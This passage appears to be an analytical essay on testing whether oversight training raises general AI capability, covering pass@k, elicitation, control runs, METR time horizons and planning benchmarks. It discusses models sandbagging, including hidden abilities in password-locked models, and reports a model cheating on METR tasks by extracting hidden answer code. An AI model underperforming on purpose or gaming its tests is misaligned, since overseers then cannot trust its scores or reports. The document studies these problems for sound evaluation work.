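Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, Lyu measured an average gain of 22.5 points with scoring programs taken from public code, but only 4.0 points with the more tolerant program. About 82% of the reported gain therefore came from a change in where the models wrote their answers. The estimate was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses. But in a 32-billion-parameter pair, whose starting model already put its answers in the box when asked, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain.

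In the same data, scoring that accepted only one answer format hid a gain. One scoring program looked for a line beginning "Answer:", which the trained models had mostly stopped writing. It gave them exactly 0% in most of the readable comparisons and reported a loss of 1.8 points on the 500 science questions. An overseer that has learned to reply with a probability or a one-word verdict could likewise fail a programming test because of its answer format.

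Tools and other parts of a scaffold can make an even larger difference. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), agents answered one group of questions correctly 1.7% of the time in a single completion and 27.2% with one round of interaction. If testers gave that round to the trained model but not to the starting model, they would count the scaffold's effect as a gain from training.

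Length limits are easy to overlook because both models usually face the same one. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models that their developers had started from, all of which reason at length before answering. Yang treats a score as the product of two numbers:

score = share of answers finished × accuracy of finished answers

At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from a change in the share of answers the models finished. Yang then selected the problems on which trained models had finished more often and scored higher at the 4,000-token limit. The starting models scored 44% on these problems, but 80% when their limit was raised to 64,000 tokens, above the trained models' 68%. Such training is a real improvement for someone who pays for short answers, but it would be wrong to conclude that the starting models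 couldn't solve the problems. Training an overseer to reach verdicts quickly could give the same false impression.

### Counting the problems solved in many attempts

A model may know how to solve a problem and still usually get it wrong. Testers can look for such abilities with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. They sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate

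pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. Testers average the result over all the problems in a benchmark, as *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) describes.

Suppose testers sample 256 answers to one problem from each model, and the starting model gets 8 right while the trained model gets 128 right.

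| Model | Correct out of 256 | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8 | 3.1% | 22.7% | 90.4% |
| Trained model | 128 | 50.0% | 99.7% | nearly 100% |

With one attempt, the trained model appears far more capable than the starting model, but with 64 attempts its lead is under 10 points. Training therefore mostly made the model more likely to produce answers that the starting model could already find. The lead is largest at eight attempts, where it reaches 77 points, which is a good reason to publish the whole curve rather than the result for one number of attempts.

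Both models must have the same number of attempts, because comparing the trained model's pass@1 with the starting model's pass@64 gives the starting model 64 times as much compute. A high pass@k is also useful only if there is a way to recognise a correct answer among the failures. A programmer with automatic tests can do that, but someone asking for legal advice probably can't, so the starting model's 90% is of little use to them.

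Lucky guesses inflate pass@k when k is large. Sixteen random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 99% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a probability task with only 30 possible answers, on which a starting model reached a perfect pass@k with 8,192 attempts. Even on the AIME competition, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Testers can guard against this by using problems whose answers are too complex to guess, reading the reasoning behind rare successes, or counting a problem as solved only after several correct attempts.

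### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Many overseers are trained with reinforcement learning, so it matters whether that method gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in mathematics, programming and questions about images.

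The trained models scored higher when each model had one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run that Yue and colleagues tracked, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The starting models could solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could.

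Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the models' reasoning. On the hardest solved problems from a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results are even less likely to be luck, since a program has to pass every test.

They also found an exception, a model that had learned from the written reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 and scored higher than its starting model at every k. A critic that learns from GPT-4o's critiques may therefore gain abilities that its starting model lacked, even if reinforcement learning alone would not have produced them.

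Later work on ProRL, which ran reinforcement learning for an unusually long time, reported that the set of solvable problems does grow, mostly where the starting model is weak. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its starting model at every point on their AIME curves. It also found that the curves shift when testers change how randomly a model chooses its words, so testers also need to optimise that setting separately for each model.

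The clearest counterexample is *AuXSpec* (2026), in which a 27-billion-parameter model learned to write program specifications that a computer can check. After 256 attempts per problem, the model trained by reinforcement learning had solved 96.3% of the problems and the starting model 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. With eight attempts, the trained model had already solved 88.2%, more than the starting model solved with 256. The lead shrank from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

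Small replications add little evidence to either side. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens a model's existing abilities without expanding them, after a run on Qwen3-14B in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 values match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the fall may come from a single problem.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why the pass@k curves would cross. It treats a model as a mixture of solution strategies that it applies to many problems, and training as a shift of probability towards the strategies that earn reward most often. At large k, pass@k depends mainly on the hardest problems, and a strategy that works only on those can lose probability as the more often rewarded ones gain it. This is plausible, but the theory assumes a fixed set of strategies,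 so it can't show whether training ever creates a new one.

Some experiments suggest that training can combine old skills into new ones. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned functions f and g separately, and reinforcement learning then taught them to calculate f(g(x)). In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), Cheng, Yin and colleagues had models combine facts stored in their weights with facts in the prompt. Reinforcement learning produced the combination only if the model had already mastered both parts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that knew the separate steps of a calculation also had to see a few two-part examples before they gained anything from reinforcement learning on chains of those steps.

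*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. It removed from the training data every puzzle whose solution had the pattern A/B + C or a longer pattern built on it. The starting model could write such expressions, but hardly ever for a puzzle that needed one, even with 512 times the attempts. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to use the pattern anyway. This counts as a new ability only if knowing when to use a step is part of the skill, and for most practical purposes it is.

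Yang's comparison of 20 models gives the best sense of how large the gains typically are. In the 16 cases where the starting model nearly always finished in time, training on mathematics raised the accuracy of finished physics answers by about 3 points on average. On every test set, problems that the trained model solved but the starting model failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just five held up after Yang took more samples and read the answers. For ProRL's second version, the whole physics gain at the length limit used in training came from finishing more answers in time.

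Reinforcement learning therefore seems mostly to improve reliability, but also to add new abilities where the starting model is weak or has the parts of a skill but not the whole. This is somewhat reassuring about critics that learn from answer keys. It applies poorly to Transluce's planned overseer, because that overseer would begin with large-scale prediction training, which these experiments did not test.

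### Light fine-tuning of both models

Prompts and repeated attempts can miss an ability that a model almost never shows, so testers can fine-tune both models on a few examples of the target task before comparing them. A few examples can't teach much programming, but they can teach a model that the task calls for working programs and undo an overseer's habit of replying with verdicts.

To learn how well this works, researchers need a model with an ability they know it has. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models in 2024 by training a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, using the score with the password as the ceiling.

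A single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Demonstrations from a weaker model raised the score above that model's own level but left it well below the ceiling. Scores on explaining mistakes in code, an oversight skill, also stayed well below the ceiling, even with good demonstrations.

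Reinforcement learning also often worked when the team could score answers but had no demonstrations. It depended on the locked model already producing some good answers by chance. On the mathematics problems, the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely produced answers worth rewarding, and the results were poor.

Fine-tuning on one subject could also unlock another, even when the team had locked the two with different passwords. Oversight training could likewise bring out unrelated abilities, which would look like broad spillover. But fine-tuning on a subject the team had never locked did little to unlock the others.

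Newer tests show that no single method is enough. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), two password-locked models reached 58% and 51% accuracy with five worked examples in the prompt, while ordinary fine-tuning averaged between 18% and 39%. The order reversed for a model whose ability the researchers had suppressed in another way, which reached about 27% with the examples and 55% to 58% with fine-tuning. The fine-tuning results also varied a great deal between runs. Testers should therefore try both methods and keep each model's best result.

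Light fine-tuning can also make an apparent gain disappear. Lyu cites a 2026 study by Wang and Heckel that adapted every model, including the starting models, to the benchmark's format and style before comparing them. The fine-tuned models' lead then largely vanished. The same adaptation would be a good test for the critics described earlier, because their developers mostly compared them with starting models that had not been adapted this way.

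Sandbagging is a harder case because the model underperforms deliberately. If the starting model sandbagged and oversight training stopped it, testers would mistake the higher scores for spillover. They would miss real spillover if the trained overseer sandbagged. The second possibility deserves attention because an overseer trained to detect sandbagging would also have learned a lot about how testers look for it.

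Fine-tuning is useful because it changes the weights directly and doesn't depend on the model responding honestly to a request. But Greenblatt and colleagues caution that a password is a simple rule, and that real models might hide abilities in more complicated ways or never show them often enough for reinforcement learning to find. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds that recoveries of hidden abilities have so far come from models that weren't built to resist recovery. Failing to find a hidden ability is therefore weaker evidence than finding one.

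### Control runs

The methods described so far show whether the trained model is better, but not whether the oversight content of its training made it better, since any further training might have had the same effect. To test that, researchers need control runs, which repeat the training without the oversight content.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, changing only the reward rule between runs, and measured the gain on MATH-500.

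| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about mathematics, yet they produced a gain of 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Without the controls, readers would have credited the full 29.1 points to learning from correct answers.

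Shao and colleagues noticed that the model often writes its reasoning as computer code, which it can't run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it used code and 28.0% when it didn't. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to 90% or more. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to about 58%. That increase is well under half of the gain from random rewards, so a preference for code explains at most part of the gain.

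Researchers still disagree about what explains the rest. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes it to a detail of the training algorithm that can amplify whatever the model already tends to do. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training makes the model retrieve memorised answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports evidence for memorisation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the remaining text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the Qwen model.

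Poor elicitation of the starting model may also explain much of the gain. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a company blog post about the paper of the same name, notes that critics put the starting model's true score at 64.3% rather than 49.4%. If the trained models' published scores stayed the same, the gain from random rewards would fall from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct ones from 29.1 to 14.2. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also stresses that small differences in prompt format can substantially change this model's baseline score.

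Shao and colleagues found that training with uninformative rewards improved Llama and OLMo models little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. A control run on one model therefore can't replace a control run on another. This complicates the research on critics, because so many of those experiments started from Qwen models.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used random rewards as a measuring tool. They trained versions of the model OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training. Two versions both scored 3.5% on arithmetic problems, but after identical training with correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. The equal starting scores did not reflect a large difference in how much ability a little training could bring out.

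Their results also suggest that training data meant as an unrelated control should not mention the task being measured. In one experiment, they replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, every measurement stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Even a brief reference to mathematics can therefore elicit mathematical ability.

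Results also varied widely between runs. In another experiment, one group of 16 runs gained 4.5 points on average, while its best run rose from 13.5% to 80%. A single control run could easily suggest that random rewards have no effect or a very large one, so researchers need several runs of each kind and should compare their averages.

For an overseer, two controls would be most informative. One gives the starting model the same amount of training on unrelated data. The other uses the real oversight questions but shuffles the answers among them, so the model sees the same material and the same mix of verdicts but can't learn which verdict is right. Training on shuffled answers may make the model worse, particularly when it learns by imitation, and this would make the true answers look more valuable than they are. Comparing this control with the run on unrelated data helps testers notice the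 problem.

### Dividing a ten-point rise

In this invented example, a starting model scores 50% on a programming benchmark and the overseer trained from it scores 60%, both with a default prompt. The testers search for better elicitation, do the two sets of control runs, and then search equally hard for better elicitation of each resulting model.

| Model and conditions | Score | Step | What the step measures |
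|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, default prompt | 50% | | |
| Starting model, best elicitation | 54% | +4 | Elicitation |
| After equal training on unrelated data, best elicitation | 56% | +2 | Extra training of any kind |
| After oversight training with shuffled answers, best elicitation | 57% | +1 | Oversight material without correct answers |
| Overseer, best elicitation | 60% | +3 | Correct oversight answers |

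In this version, the overseer already reached its best score with the default prompt. The genuine gain is 6 points, 4 of which come from oversight training, so the capability spillover is 4 points rather than 10.

Now suppose that better elicitation had raised the overseer to 63%, because the default prompt let it revert to short verdicts. The genuine gain would be 9 points and the spillover 7. The apparent gain would still be 10, which is the genuine 9 plus the starting model's shortfall of 4, minus the overseer's shortfall of 3. An uncontrolled comparison can look about right by accident when two errors nearly cancel.

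Steps of one or two points are also smaller than the standard errors of most benchmarks. A team with modest resources would do better to skip the shuffled-answer run than to run every control once on a small test.

### Whether elicited ability should count

People worried about the deployed model have good reason to count all 10 points, because most users never search for a better prompt. Those users would have got 50% from the starting model and will get 60% from the overseer. A determined attacker might have found a prompt that got 54% from the starting model, in which case the overseer adds only 6 points. The risk added by elicited ability therefore depends on how hard users try to elicit it.

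A small gain in reliability on each step can make a large difference over a long task. If training raises a model's success rate per step from 90% to 99%, its chance of finishing a 20-step task without error rises from about 12% to about 82%. A test that allows many attempts at single steps would show no new ability, because the starting model could already do every step, but only the trained model could do the whole task dependably. The starting model could not make up for this by trying again if a mistake were irreversible.

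The argument against counting elicited ability is that the result would depend on how well someone tested the starting model. After the same training, a laboratory that had used a poor prompt would report a large rise in capability, while one that had used a good prompt would report almost none. Elicited gains are also weak evidence about Steinhardt's decoupling claim. If a better prompt could have produced the same 4 points, they don't show that learning to oversee requires or produces a stronger general model.

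Each position is right about a different question, so a laboratory should publish more than one number. It needs the overseer's best absolute score, whatever the cause, to decide on safeguards. That score is 60% in the first version of the example and 63% in the second. It also needs the difference in score between the overseer and the control trained on unrelated data to judge decoupling, with all the models elicited equally well.

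## Tests of agentic work and planning

Most of the scores compared so far come from tests that ask a question and mark one answer. An agent runs a command, reads the output and decides what to do next, sometimes hundreds of times before anyone marks the result. The research organisation METR measures how well AI systems work on their own. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) says that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with knowing how to do any single step. Training that improved only the ability to string actions together could leave question-and-answer scores unchanged.

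Small gains in reliability add up over a long task, as the earlier 20-step example showed, and an agent can become more reliable without getting more steps right on the first attempt. If it gets each of 40 steps right 95% of the time, learning to notice and fix half of its mistakes raises its chance of finishing the task from 13% to 36%. On a test of single steps that counts only first attempts, it would score 95% both before and after.

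Some oversight training gives practice in agentic skills beyond noticing mistakes. An investigator that searches for failures in a subject model forms a guess, tests it and revises it, roughly as a programmer does to find a bug. Transluce's planned overseer would work in a similar way. An explainer that writes a single description of a neuron gets no such practice, so agentic tests matter most for overseers that learn by acting.

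### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known measure of agentic ability is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It describes how difficult the tasks are, and an agent that succeeds usually takes much less time than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results and methods that METR updates, and a post by METR (2026) from March on the statistics behind it, describe the procedure:

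1. METR assembles about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person between one second and more than 20 hours.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no usable times, it relies mainly on expert estimates.
3. The model attempts each task six to eight times, inside a scaffold that gives it tools, and each attempt passes or fails.
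4. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

where σ is the S-shaped function used earlier for latent ability, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Similar tasks form families, and METR gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

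If oversight training doubles a model's horizon from one hour to two and its slope stays at 0.9, the term inside σ rises by 0.9 × ln 2, or about 0.62, for every task.

| Human time for the task | Success before | Success after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 90% | 95% | 4 |
| 15 minutes | 78% | 87% | 9 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 65% | 15 |
| 4 hours | 22% | 35% | 13 |
| 16 hours | 8% | 13% | 6 |

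When a model's 50% time horizon doubles from one hour to two, its success rate on one-hour tasks rises only from 50% to 65%. The gain depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and this slope differs between models. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope near 0.6, and with that slope the same doubling would raise success from 50% to 60%.

The 50% point is also an average across tasks of that length, and success rates on individual tasks can vary widely. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

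### A modest gain inside a wide interval

In January, METR (2026) reported a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5 on version 1.1 of its task suite, with a 95% interval of 117 to 480 minutes. The critics in earlier experiments often gained about 3 points. Near the 50% mark, with a slope of 0.9, a gain of 3 points would lengthen GPT-5's horizon by about 14%, from 214 minutes to 245. That change is too small to detect by comparing two published intervals. If the trained model's interval were about as wide and the errors were independent, its horizon would have to be roughly 2.7 times as long as GPT-5's, or more than nine hours, for the difference to be significant.

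METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in these intervals, which it builds separately for each model by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts. That uncertainty matters when estimating how GPT-5 would do on software work in general, but much of it cancels when comparing an overseer with its starting model if the testers pair the results task by task, as they would pair benchmark questions.

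When METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to a widely used framework called Inspect, it ran five models under both and reported the results in a January post. The horizon of o3, an OpenAI model, was 94 minutes (49 to 171) under Vivaria and 78 minutes (39 to 150) under Inspect. The intervals overlapped for both o3 and GPT-4o, so they didn't reveal a difference, but a paired test across task scores found that both models had done significantly better under Vivaria.

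The GPT-5 pattern allows a rough estimate of how much pairing helps. The estimate assumes 60 tasks near a model's horizon, with six attempts at each. The model always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time. If the starting and trained models attempted different random sets of 60 such tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 7.8 points, and it would take a gap of 15 points, equivalent to a doubled horizon, to reach significance. If they attempted the same 60 tasks and training affected all of them alike, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and a gain of 4 points, equivalent to a horizon about 20% longer, would be enough. Real training will help on some tasks and hurt on others, and tasks in one family resemble each other, so the true standard error is above 2.2 points. Testers who want a horizon as well as a success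 rate can resample the task families, using the same sample for both models each time, and calculate the ratio of the two horizons.

An old time-horizon estimate for the starting model can't replace testing it again. When METR updated its task suite, GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes and an early GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, though neither model had changed.

Because of how the curve is fitted, a model's horizon can also fall when its performance improves, a problem specific to this measure. When METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded in every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted slope shallower, which lengthened the estimated horizon. Among the models METR checked, only Opus 4.6 showed a substantial drop, because it was closest to the limit of the suite,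 but an overseer that had only stopped making careless mistakes could show the same drop. The obvious precaution is to fit both models with one shared slope. METR found that a single slope for all models also predicted results on unseen task families better than the other methods it tried.

Converting task lengths into horizons adds errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. It also found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. This error should mostly cancel in the ratio of the two models' horizons, since both models face the same task lengths.

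A second problem doesn't cancel out. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models was nearly constant across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A small overseer's horizon could easily fall in the 2-to-30-minute range, where a slight improvement would look like a large jump. For such a model I would trust the paired success rates over the horizon.

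### Very long tasks, and attempts that cheat

METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, counted five tasks of 16 hours or more among METR's 228 tasks, and none is longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. By its analysis, about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task marked as eight hours might take two.

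The newsletter Understanding AI reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. It explained that to bracket a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the model's horizon dropped from 12 hours to a little over 7, with nearly all of the drop coming from a handful of AI-research tasks.

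Cheating causes even more trouble. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had run on the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
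| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Cheating matters especially when testing overseers, because they may learn to look for flaws in tests and scoring rules as part of their training. That training might make an overseer better at finding such flaws, or less inclined to exploit them. If it only reduced cheating, the score could rise under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, because some attempts that would have cheated would now succeed honestly. If cheating counted as success, the same model's score would fall. Testers should report how often each model cheated alongside its score, and read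 a sample of the transcripts. They should also give both models identical instructions, because METR believes that the wording of a task and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

### Tasks that a model can sometimes do

A real change in capability barely moves the score on a suite that the starting model nearly always fails (a floor effect) or nearly always passes (a ceiling effect), as the first and last rows of the table of success rates show. Evaluators can avoid both problems by piloting the tasks on the starting model, keeping mainly those it solves between about 20% and 80% of the time, and then using fresh attempts for the comparison.

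**Overseers of 8 to 100 billion parameters.** The usual mistake in testing these models would be to borrow the suites that frontier companies publish, because long tasks can hide a gain in capability. A model with a horizon of five minutes and a slope of 0.9 solves 3% of four-hour tasks, and doubling its horizon raises this to only 5%. On five-minute tasks, the same doubling raises its success rate from 50% to 65%. LLaVA-Critic-R1's rise from 2.7% to 3.5% on OSWorld, the desktop test described earlier, was near the bottom of the scale, like the change on four-hour tasks.

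METR's shorter tasks are therefore still useful for models of this size, although METR publishes only 34 of its 228 tasks and asks developers not to train on them. A large collection of machine-learning code used to train an overseer could accidentally include those tasks, so its builders should search the training data for copies. The airline, retail and shopping tasks that Zeng and colleagues used are also a good choice, because models of 4 to 31 billion parameters initially scored between roughly 24% and 65% on them. But if the overseer was trained on transcripts of such work, these tasks no longer test anything outside its training.

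**Frontier overseers.** Here the older suites are the ones to avoid. In its progress report of February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged time-horizon suite as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of attempts on four of the five tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI-research problems that had been among the hardest in the suite. A September comparison, Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche*, collects scores on newer benchmarks, in percent:

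| Benchmark | Work tested | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Using a command line | 13.0 | 44.0 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| FrontierCode | Writing code ready to merge | 42.4 | 49.3 | 53.3 | 54.4 |
| DeepSWE | Complex programming | 66.6 | 68.8 | 74.1 | Not given |
| AutomationBench | Automating business processes | 20.7 | 33.2 | 41.4 | 40.0 |
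| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 52.7 | 64.4 | 73.5 | 81.8 |

All five benchmarks leave the strongest models room to improve, but some are more sensitive to differences in capability than others. Astra costs a hundred times as much per input token as Luna, but the two are only 7.5 points apart on DeepSWE, compared with 46.6 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A benchmark that hardly separates those two is unlikely to show a modest gain in general capability from oversight training. Terminal-Bench would be the better choice for an overseer built from a model like Astra or Sol, but an overseer built from a model weaker than Luna would score close to the minimum on it.

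Testers can score OSWorld 2.0 in two ways. Full scoring counts a task only if the model completes all of it, while partial scoring gives credit for each completed part. If each task has five parts that succeed or fail independently, training that raises success on each part from 50% to 60% raises the partial score by 10 points and the full score from 3% to 8%. Raising success on each part from 90% to 95% adds only 5 points to the partial score but raises the full score from 59% to 77%. Partial scoring is therefore better at showing gains in weak models, and full scoring is better for strong ones. The two methods can also rank models differently, since a model that always completes exactly four of the five parts scores 80% under partial scoring and zero under full scoring. Journal du Net gives its OSWorld 2.0 figures as percentages without stating the scoring rule, so a new overseer's score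 can't be reliably compared with them until that rule is known.

Gains in AI research ability deserve separate attention because they bear most directly on whether safety work speeds up the building of stronger systems. METR (2026) used five tasks in September to judge how much Claude Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research. One is a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another uses a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. That task is close to what a critic practises, so oversight training might raise a model's score on it without making the model a better researcher.

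Companies can also test agents on their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring is close to oversight, so a model trained for oversight might well improve there first, and that gain alone could raise the average. An average over research tasks therefore has the same weakness as an average over benchmarks, and testers should score each kind of work separately.

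Targeted practice can lengthen a measured time horizon in much the same way. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, points out that one important range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, mostly cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning engineering. One or two extra successes there would lengthen the horizon noticeably, and a developer could get them by training on similar problems. Transluce's planned overseer would train on machine-learning experiments for different reasons, but its horizon might lengthen too. The gain would be real, but it would be weak evidence that the overseer had improved at agentic work in general. Newer test suites may not settle such questions quickly either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in the full title of METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also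 getting harder to measure.

### Planning without knowledge or tools

An agent can fail because it plans badly, but also because it doesn't know a programming library or can't operate a web browser. Tests of planning alone remove the other causes by putting everything the model needs into the question. They describe a starting state, a goal and a list of actions, each with the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. A program then checks whether the model's sequence of actions is legal and reaches the goal, so the test doesn't need a judge.

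In the classic example, block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A model that tries to achieve either half of the goal right away has to undo its work. If it puts B on C first, for example, A is stuck underneath both. The shortest solution moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Solving the puzzle takes some looking ahead but no outside knowledge.

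Training data contains a lot of text about blocks problems, however, so a correct plan may partly come from memory. To address this, *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on planning competition problems in two logically identical versions, one with ordinary names and one with scrambled names. With ordinary names, GPT-5 solved about as many problems as LAMA, an established planning program. Scrambling the names lowered the scores of all the language models tested. The scrambled version is the better measure of planning for a spillover test, because a gain that appears only with ordinary names probably reflects familiarity more than planning ability.

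Another approach changes the length of the solution. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs, and found that accuracy collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain size. Critics objected that some of the failures came from the test. Ten discs take at least 1,023 moves, so a model that can work out the solution can still run out of room to write it down, and some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The Tower of Hanoi also has a well-known procedure, and following it for a thousand moves tests accurate execution more than planning. Adjustable difficulty is still useful here because it lets testers choose puzzles that a model of any size will solve some of the time, rather than always or never.

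Recognising a good plan and producing one are different skills, so oversight training might make a model better at finding flaws in plans without improving its other planning skills. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) breaks planning into separate open-ended questions, such as which actions are possible in the current state and whether a given plan works. Scoring these questions separately would help evaluators identify an improvement in oversight skill and avoid mistaking it for a general gain in planning.

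In all of these puzzles, the model gets the rules and the full situation in advance. They therefore don't test whether it would explore an unfamiliar system well or change course after a surprise, which are skills an investigator practises. The puzzles are still useful alongside the agentic tasks, because if an overseer improves on the tasks but not the puzzles, the cause is more likely to be better tool use or error recovery than better planning.

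### Scaffolds and lost tool-call formats

An agent's score depends on both the model and its scaffold. METR chooses a scaffold for each model using a small development set and fixes spurious failures before the main test. For instance, it slightly modified its usual scaffold for two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Evaluators have to take the same care with the starting model and the overseer, as with any other kind of elicitation.

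A comparison is most likely to go wrong because of tool calls. A model has to write each call in an exact format, and an overseer trained to write verdicts may have become less reliable at this. Suppose a task takes 30 tool calls and one malformed call ends the attempt. The starting model formats 99% of its calls correctly and the overseer 95%. Without formatting errors, the starting model would solve 40% of the tasks and the overseer 55%. With these errors included, and assuming they are independent, the starting model would solve about 30% and the overseer about 12%.

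| Scaffold | Starting model | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
| One malformed call ends the attempt | 30% | 12% |
| The model can correct a malformed call | 40% | 55% |

The first scaffold shows a heavy loss and the second a large gain, though both compare the same two models. The reverse can also happen if oversight training teaches the format to a starting model that was poor at it. Losing the format might also explain some of the zeros on OSWorld among models trained to solve visual problems, though nobody has published a test of this.

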